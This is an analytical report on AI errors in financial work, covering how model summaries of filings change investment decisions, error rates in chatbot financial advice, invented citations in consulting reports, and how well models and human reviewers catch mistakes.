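Professional analysts make mistakes too, and a contamination rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. The nearest thing to one comes from Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*. Working at JPMorganChase, they had a language model check reports by analysts at two firms against the web. It flagged 4.72% of the first firm's claims as errors and 2.32% of the second's. (The second figure is doubtful, because the paper prints the same number for claims that the model couldn't verify, and the shares do not add up to 100%.)

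Many of these flags were not real errors. Haque and colleagues checked some of the first firm's flags and found mostly rounding and conflicting sources. For example, one analyst wrote that Johnson & Johnson bought Momenta Pharmaceuticals for $6 billion, while the official announcement implied $6.5 billion. Still, at a rate of 2.32%, a report with 50 claims would have a 69% chance of at least one flag if flags were independent. The memo study therefore doesn't show that models introduce errors into more reports than people do.

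Haque and colleagues also tested four research products from 2025. In reports modeled on the first firm's, between 11% and 34% of the claims did not appear in the sources cited for them. That is a different measure because it includes true claims with the wrong citation, such as a correct count of Amazon's shares linked to an article that doesn't give the number.

### When nothing in the report is false

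Home Depot's net sales rose 14.1% in the quarter, but its comparable sales rose only 0.8%. Comparable sales exclude new stores and recent acquisitions, so the second figure suggests that the existing business barely grew. Codex's memo falsely said that comparable sales were "not disclosed", and a program could refute that claim. If the memo had omitted comparable sales, it would have contained no false statement about them, but a reader would still have seen only the 14.1% growth figure.

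Haque and colleagues found omissions of this kind throughout the AI reports. An analyst's report valued one company's shares at $175 if regulators damaged its search business and at $266 if it stayed dominant. The AI report gave a single target of $210, so an investor who read only that report would not learn how far the estimate could be off, or why. For Apple, the analyst forecast the number of iPhones sold and the revenue from them, while the AI report forecast only company-wide totals.

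Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how often omissions and changes of emphasis alter a decision. They used 300 quarterly reports and 297 earnings calls from S&P 100 companies, covering the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. They took only the section of each report in which managers discuss the results.

A model compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. A second model then read either the full document or the summary and gave probabilities for three outcomes over the next quarter: bearish (a return below −5%), neutral, or bullish (above 5%). Lee and colleagues averaged three readings and took the most probable outcome as the decision. A decision flip occurs when the summary and the full document lead to different decisions.

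When the second model read simple summaries by GPT-5.4-mini instead of the full text, its decision flipped for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls. The second model's own inconsistency explains some of these flips, but rereading the full text flipped its decision for only 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls. Summaries by three other models also caused more than twice as many flips as rereading did.

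The flip rate misses smaller changes, so Lee and colleagues also measured how far the probabilities moved:

distance = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities

If the full text gives 0.2 for bearish, 0.3 for neutral and 0.5 for bullish, and the summary gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the distance between them is 0.1. For filings, the average distance was 0.153 with simple summaries and 0.050 on rereading.

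### What the summaries dropped

Lee and colleagues split the documents into single facts and had a model sort them into headlines, context and boilerplate. Context meant anything that changes how to read a headline, such as a caveat, a comparison with last year, or a note that a gain was a one-off. It made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Summaries of earnings calls, which are shorter than filings, kept most of the context.

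The researchers tested whether missing context caused the flips by adding it back to the summaries that had changed a decision. This restored the original decision for 37% of the filings, compared with 16 to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts instead. Context therefore accounts for about half of the 37%, and the rest could come from extra text or chance. For calls, adding the context restored 33% of the original decisions, and adding the other facts restored 19 to 27%.

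The add-back test is the best evidence that omission alone can change a decision, because it left every sentence of the summary unchanged. It doesn't rule out false statements in the summaries that changed decisions. In one example, Lockheed Martin's managers told investors that they could not yet put a figure on the opportunity from Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, and warned of possible further losses on older programs. One summary left out the warning and called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside". The full call led to a neutral decision and this summary led to a bullish one, but the summary had overstated what the managers said as well as omitting their warning.

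The instructions may also have caused part of the loss. The prompt for simple summaries required exactly one fact or figure per bullet and prohibited combining facts, which makes it hard to write "sales rose 14.1%, mostly because of an acquisition".

In a smaller test, Lee and colleagues varied the length limit for summaries from 5 to 40 bullets. Longer summaries moved the probabilities less, but the flip rate stayed well above the rereading rate.

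Decisions based on two models' summaries of the same document agreed only about 75% of the time. Some models' summaries made decisions on particular companies more bullish and others more bearish, so a firm that uses one model for all its summaries may consistently tilt its decisions without knowing it.

### Repairing the summaries

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of shortening the documents. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped, averaged over the two models that made them.

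| Method | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Simple summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary that keeps context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Two models' summaries merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Better of two summaries, after checking the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Automatic deletion of words (LLMLingua) | 49.8% | 59.7% |

The context method changes only the prompt, adding instructions to keep the comparison or caveat that gives each point its meaning and to explain what each figure implies. This reduced flips on filings by about ten percentage points, more than chance would explain. The improvement on calls, which had lost less context to begin with, could be due to chance.

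The new prompt for the summarizing model also specified that another model would make an investment decision from the bullets, and that the bullets should lead to the same decision as the full text. Some of the improvement may come from stating that goal rather than from keeping context.

The most elaborate method, called Agentic Context Compression, starts with two context-preserving summaries written by different models. An agent looks for places where the summaries disagree, searches the source for the relevant passages, and picks the summary that overstates less. In the Lockheed Martin case, it chose the one that kept both the uncertainty and the warning. The agent is not allowed to edit the summaries, because its edits in early trials tended to remove the context.

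This method had the lowest flip rates, but its lead over the context prompt alone is small and could be due to chance. Its calls also cost nearly twice as much, $7.52 against $3.82 for the whole set, so changing the prompt is a sensible first step for a firm. Even the best method flipped about one decision in five, roughly three times the rate at which decisions flipped on rereading, so important decisions should still be based on the full document.

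### What a flip means for an investor

A flipped decision may be better than the original. Lee and colleagues treat the decision from the full text as the standard, but a model can misjudge a long filing, and a good summary could correct the mistake. The flip rate also counts a move from neutral to bullish the same as a move from bearish to bullish.

Two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, made all the decisions. They made the same choice about 90% of the time when they reread a document. A larger model or a human analyst might notice that a summary lacks a comparison and go back to the source, but the study didn't test either. Each decision was also based on a single document, without the share price or any other information an investor would have.

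In a case study, Lee and colleagues tested the summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. They measured the correlation between the product's ranking of companies and the companies' ranking by actual returns in the next quarter. With Agentic Context Compression, the correlation was 8.3% higher than with the full documents and 23.8% higher than with simple summaries, so simple summaries lowered it by about 12% compared with the full documents. The researchers report only relative changes over three quarters, not the correlations themselves, so the gains could be small or partly luck.

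The result also shows that staying close to the source and being right are different goals. The checked summaries still changed some decisions, yet they led to better forecasts than the full text did. Perhaps the product handles short texts better, or some of the changes were improvements.

### Whether an omission is a hallucination

Researchers classify omissions in several ways:

- *HALoGEN* (2025), a general test of hallucination, counts a deletion only when it introduces an unsupported fact. That happened in 7% of one set of samples, compared with 49% for inserted facts.
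- *HAD* (2025) similarly includes the omission of key details among factual errors if it leads to facts being presented incorrectly.
- *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) goes further and treats incomplete coverage of the user's restrictions as "intent hallucination".
- *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), on speech recognition, puts omissions under errors that are not hallucinations.

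This report counts a statement or inference as a hallucination only if it is false, unsupported or invalid, which fits the narrower rule in HALoGEN and HAD. "Net sales rose 14.1%" is true and supported even when the comparable figure is missing. "Home Depot's existing stores grew strongly" would be a hallucination, because the omitted figure contradicts it. Codex's "not disclosed" is a factual hallucination, and the summary's confident line about Golden Dome arguably is too.

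The distinction between omission and invention matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025), which studies models that describe images, counts omission as a kind of hallucination but traces omissions to low confidence about what the image shows and inventions to false associations. It reports that existing methods for reducing omissions often increased inventions. Nobody appears to have tested this on financial summaries, but a model required to attach a comparison to every figure might invent one when the filing has none.

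Checks for false statements will also miss most omissions. A check that compares a summary's numbers with the filing would pass "net sales rose 14.1%" every time. Medical researchers have gone further in treating omission as a separate problem. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report that omissions are now the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records. Their detector learns what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used, then looks for important information missing from a new summary. It takes under 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. Analysts' older notes could serve the same purpose in finance, although analysts often disagree about which facts matter.

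## Where the harm falls and how well reviewers catch errors

An error in a draft does little harm if someone corrects it before anyone relies on it. Otherwise, the harm depends on who acts on the error, how much money they commit and whether they can undo the decision. Some of this harm is documented, but much of it appears only in tests or hypothetical examples.

### Which errors do the damage

The entries in this table are judgments based on how each kind of work is done, not measured losses.

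| Use | Most damaging error | Who bears the cost | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity research | Wrong figure or trend, or a missing caveat | Investors who trade on the report | The report, yes; the trade, only at a new price |
| Portfolio and risk calculation | Wrong formula or period | The fund's investors or the bank | Yes, if someone finds it before a loss |
| Automated trading | Any error that changes an order | The owner of the account | Rarely |
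| Client advice | Invented rule or missing deadline | The client | Often not |
| Accounting and compliance | Wrong figure or invented exemption | The company, its investors or a customer | Partly; a penalty may remain |

Most current use is internal, where an error usually wastes staff time rather than losing a client's money. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the industry's top five uses of AI are back-office functions. Process automation was the most common, with 79% at the pilot stage or beyond.

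FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, gives a hypothetical example from equity research. A market analysis tool wrongly reports that a bank missed its earnings target, citing a press release that doesn't exist, and the bank's share price drops temporarily. The firm behind the tool can correct the story, but an investor who sold during the drop can't buy the shares back at the same price after the price recovers.

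In risk calculation, logical errors probably matter more than factual ones, because the inputs often come straight from a database. Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example in one year out of 20. If returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero, that one-in-20 loss is 1.645 times the standard deviation. The two-asset portfolio in the earlier example had a true standard deviation of 21.8%, so its VaR on $100 million is about $35.9 million. The model's faulty formula, even with the arithmetic done correctly, gives a standard deviation of 18.5% and a VaR of $30.5 million. A fund that relied on the lower figure would take more risk than it intended, and might not find out until it had a bad year.

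FINOS also describes a model that writes VaR code using a function that doesn't exist. This error is relatively easy to catch because the code normally stops with an error message. Code that runs with the wrong formula gives no warning, and the audit of *BuySideFlow* submissions found far more formula and numerical errors than crashes. The size of the error is also hard to estimate in advance. Mannix (2026) reports in *As LLMs spread, quants confront ‘lexical risk’* that users find the uncertainty in generative models hard to measure.

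Automated trading leaves the least time for correction, since a system can place an order before anyone has read its reasoning. The faults in TradingAgents described earlier show how a hallucination could cost money, but they came from experiments and software updates, and none is tied to a recorded loss.

The compliance examples are hypothetical too. In one from FINOS, a chatbot gives false advice that a type of transaction is exempt from money-laundering reports, citing a clause that isn't in the law. A bank that followed this advice could file the missing reports later, but it would already have broken the rule. In another, a model's summary of a loan application includes a past bankruptcy that never happened, and the lender turns the applicant down. The harm falls on the applicant, who may never learn the reason.

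A small error in company accounts can still be serious. *FinVerBench* notes that 5% is a common rule of thumb for whether a misstatement matters, but SEC staff guidance from 1999 warns against relying on any numerical threshold alone. For example, an error of 1% of revenue could turn a small profit into a loss.

### Saturn's test of advice to consumers

The most detailed evidence is on client advice, although it comes from test questions rather than people's actual losses. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (September 2026) tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. Each question was asked five times, giving about 10,900 answers, and Saturn reports that the models made mistakes 57% of the time. That average covers 17 models because Saturn left out one that had been retired, according to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of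 the time, study finds* (2026).

The 57% of answers that failed include incomplete answers as well as false ones. To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. If an answer needed six such items and a model got each one right 87% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 43% of the time, which matches the average pass rate Saturn found.

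Randall gives part of the breakdown of failures. The last column shows these figures as shares of all answers, assuming each failed answer has one label.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | about 21% |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | about 10% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | about 3.5% |
| Used outdated rules | 2.3% | about 1.3% |
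| Other types | 36.1% | about 21% |

Only the invented and outdated rules are clearly factual hallucinations, and together they affected about one answer in 20. The other types of failure may include more hallucinations. More than half of the failures were omissions, which can still hurt a client. For example, a client who learns about a tax allowance but not its deadline may lose the allowance.

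The models failed 46% of the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 88% of the hard ones, which combined several tax rules and precise figures. The best model, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, failed 39% of all questions and 67% of the hard ones. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%, so people who can't afford an adviser are also likely to get worse answers.

Some of the wrong answers would have been expensive to follow. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an error explaining a pension tax rule that could have led to a £17,500 charge, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. Another model invented a rule letting borrowers stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. Chen (2026), in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*, reports that a Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday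 would not affect their credit score.

People appear to act on such answers. Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell told the Financial Times that some advisers had heard from clients who had received unusual suggestions from AI and wanted to know whether the steps had already caused them problems. InvestmentNews' *AI platforms are giving ultra-wealthy families flawed financial answers, study finds* cites a report by the public relations firm 5W, in which 66% of generative AI users had asked it for financial advice and 85% reported acting on its recommendations. Neither source shows how much money anyone lost.

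Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI software to more than 750 advice firms, whose 6,500 advisers compete with free chatbots for clients. It also has a policy interest, since it asks in its summary whether a shift away from "excessive regulation" would help close the gap in access to advice. These interests are a reason to look closely at the strict marking, but the £17,500 error is still an error.

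AI advice can also be sound in general but fail on specific rules. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that it encourages people to save more, diversify and take less risk as they age. But it often fails to adjust properly when someone loses their job, and it lets portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. A person with a simple question about saving therefore faces much less risk than one about to make a pension withdrawal.

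### Invented sources in consulting reports

The clearest documented cases in professional work come from large accounting and consulting firms. In October 2025, KPMG released *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how organizations use AI agents. The firm withdrew it after several organizations said its claims about them were untrue, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said...*.

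GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the report's 45 citations. InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian article, gives the results:

- Five citations led to genuine sources.
- Another 28 used the names of real organizations or articles, but changed the titles and added invented details.
- The other 12 were too vague for anyone to establish whether the source existed.

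GPTZero estimated that about half of the claims in KPMG's report were invented or wrongly attributed to companies. For example, KPMG wrote that the airline Emirates had a chatbot called Sara that could change bookings on its own, but Sara is a mobile assistant from 2023 that can't change bookings. KPMG also wrote that UBS had built AI agents into its investment advice and risk management. UBS called this claim factually incorrect. GPTZero benefits from publicity about undetected AI text, but the organizations' denials don't depend on its software.

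Withdrawing the report did not undo all the harm, because false claims from it had already reached ChatGPT and Gemini. An analyst comparing how banks use AI could ask a model about UBS and get KPMG's false claim, with KPMG cited as the source. A program that checks answers against their sources would pass this answer, because the error is in the source.

TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported in August 2026 that PwC was believed to have published several AI-generated reports with invented citations and footnotes between 2024 and 2026. TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* reported that the Financial Times and other publications had confirmed the hallucinations.

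These were general business reports, so they are not evidence of invented figures in audits or investment research. They mainly harmed the firms' reputations and the organizations they misdescribed. Still, both firms employ large numbers of people to check other companies' figures, and KPMG's false references stayed public for about eight months.

### How often errors get past review

Surveys suggest that errors also reach clients in ordinary finance work, but these surveys measure only what people believe or report. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of finance professionals believed an AI-generated error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past year. The other 38% were confident that none had.

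The survey comes from Macabacus, which makes software for producing and checking financial models and presentations. The headline of its press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), omits the internal decision-makers. Randall's headline goes further and presents a belief held by most respondents as a fact about most firms. An error that reached only a respondent's boss would count toward the 62% but would not support either headline.

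The press release says that the report draws on "a survey of Macabacus' 75,000 users" and on conversations with hundreds of clients and prospects, but it does not say how many users responded. People who already use checking software may also be more alert to errors than peers who do not. Macabacus also sells AI-powered review tools, which the release describes after saying that most firms lack the layer of review needed to catch AI errors.

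Many respondents had no specific error in mind. Randall writes that 46% of the 62% chose "probably, but no one noticed", which would leave about a third of all respondents with firmer grounds for their answer. The 46% could also refer to everyone surveyed, in which case only 16% had firmer grounds.

A figure of 62% over a year is also compatible with good review. If someone sends out one AI-assisted document a week for 48 weeks, and each has a 2% chance of containing an error that review missed, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98⁴⁸, or 62%. About 40% of the unreviewed memos in Luo and colleagues' study contained a wrong claim, so a rate of 2% after review would mean the reviewers had caught nearly everything.

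A second survey has a firmer basis because it covered errors that someone had found. Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate, but 26% also say errors...*, reports that about a quarter of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that had reached the board or people outside the company. O'Bannon (2026), in *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, appears to describe the same survey and, like Macabacus, leaves the internal audience out of the headline. Neither survey separates a wrong revenue figure from a misspelled name, so we can learn little from them about how much harm the errors did.

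### Whether models can check accounts

A firm could use a second model to check the first one's work. *FinVerBench* tests one part of that job, deciding whether a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement agree. It uses the annual filings of 43 large US companies. In each test case, a program changed one number, usually by 0.5% to 20%, so that it no longer matched the others. For example, net income might differ between the income statement and the cash flow statement.

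The main comparison used 62 sets of statements with an error and 43 without one. The table shows how often each system flagged them.

| System | Errors detected | False alarms on correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
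| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |
| Program with 15 fixed checks | 51.6% | 0% |

Seven of the 14 models flagged every set of statements, so their perfect detection rate doesn't show that they can tell statements with errors from those without.

The false alarms rarely came from bad arithmetic. In Cisco's correct statements, GPT-4.1 added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in items that the simplified statements did not list. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 had found a real but harmless difference like this one. These false alarms are logical hallucinations because GPT-4.1 drew a conclusion that did not follow from its correct sums.

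The prompt probably contributed to the problem, because it gave the models a list of relationships to check without a warning that some items might be missing. *FinVerBench* includes a prompt with that warning, but the comparison did not use it. The comparison also ran each model only once on each case. It is therefore too limited to establish that Claude Opus 4.6 is generally a worse checker than the older Claude Sonnet 4.

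Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is also too high. Some altered numbers had decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the model sometimes flagged the decimals as suspicious. When the altered numbers were rounded like the rest, it detected 49 of 62 errors (79.0%), still without a false alarm.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sets of statements contain an error. With a detection rate of 79.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 would find about 16 of them. The test included only 43 correct sets, so the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%, which could mean as many as 80 false alarms. GPT-4.1 would find all 20 errors but also flag about 934 correct sets, so a reviewer would have to examine almost everything.

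The fixed program is a useful complement because, with its original 15 checks, it never raised a false alarm. In the full set of nearly 2,000 cases, it caught every mismatch between two statements, but only 14.2% of errors in comparisons between years. Expanding it to 30 checks raised detection to 100%, but it also flagged every correct set, for much the same reason as GPT-4.1. It is sensible to let the program test relationships that must hold exactly, and to use a model for the rest only after measuring how often that model raises false alarms.

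Neither can catch an error that is consistent throughout, such as a false cost with every total recalculated to match. Only a comparison with the original records would show it.

### What human reviewers can do

*False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that accountants tend to treat hallucination as a governance issue first and a technology issue second, and see human review as essential. In the Macabacus survey, 85% of respondents spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that, in a study by the software company Datarails, the vast majority of chief financial officers did not trust AI to produce material ready for the board.

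Half an hour is not long enough to check a full research memo. If the memo makes 50 claims, the reviewer has 36 seconds for each, but the financial experts in Hu and colleagues' test typically needed a minute or two to look up a single current figure. At 90 seconds each, the reviewer could check 20 claims. If one of the 50 were wrong and the reviewer chose which to check at random, the chance of finding the error would be 40%. Reviewers can improve on this by starting with the figures that support the recommendation and redoing the calculations based on them.

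Reviewers' attention is a second limit on how well they catch errors. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about "automation complacency", in which workers stop noticing the mistakes of a model that is usually right. This is a concern rather than a measured effect, but the error rates make it plausible. When 1.2% of claims are wrong, a reviewer reads about 80 correct claims for each wrong one. At 0.03%, the lowest rate in *AgenticFinBench*, the reviewer reads more than 3,000. As models improve and errors become rarer, reviewers may become more likely to miss each one.

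A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to some drafts before review and counting how many the reviewers find. It should remove any they miss before the drafts go out. The added errors should include both false figures and logical errors, such as comparing a half-year figure with a quarterly one.

The Macabacus survey also found that AI had made 43% of analysts and associates more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors. Randall suggests that this gap makes it easier for errors to get through. It could equally help catch them, because the less confident senior staff do the final review. A confident senior reviewer who assumes that a junior colleague has already checked the figures would be worse.

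Written controls are less common than checking. In the survey, 23% of firms had what Macabacus calls comprehensive guardrails, meaning approved tools, accuracy checks, brand compliance and a structured review process. Among people who used AI daily or weekly, 36% worked at firms with no guardrails. When asked what would make them more confident, 27% of respondents each chose a record of everything the AI had changed and mandatory human review at each handoff, and 25% chose automatic checks in the software they already use.

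A record of changes would help most with reviewers' limited time. If each figure came with a link to its source and each ratio with its formula, the reviewer could spend those 36 seconds checking rather than searching. Each link needs to lead to the right company, period and row, since the false NVIDIA answer also had numbered citations.

### What regulators expect

According to Chen, the December 2025 oversight report from FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, treats generative AI as a technology that firms must supervise, and requires formal governance programs and human review of output that customers see. Chen adds that SEC examiners also scrutinize firms' AI capabilities. "Requires" may be too strong, because FINRA's annual oversight reports generally explain how existing rules apply and do not create new ones.

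Human review of what customers see is a final check, and it has the weaknesses described earlier. It would work better if verification gates tested the figures first.

Supervision by brokerage firms does not protect people who ask a public chatbot about a pension on their own. This gap could be large in Britain, where about one adult in five would let AI make financial decisions for them and only about 9% receive regulated advice, according to surveys that 金融界 cites. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, has studied the use of language models for consumer guidance. *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two FCA pilots. In one, models wrote simple definitions, and researchers compared automated scores for them with human scores. This research set no requirements for firms.
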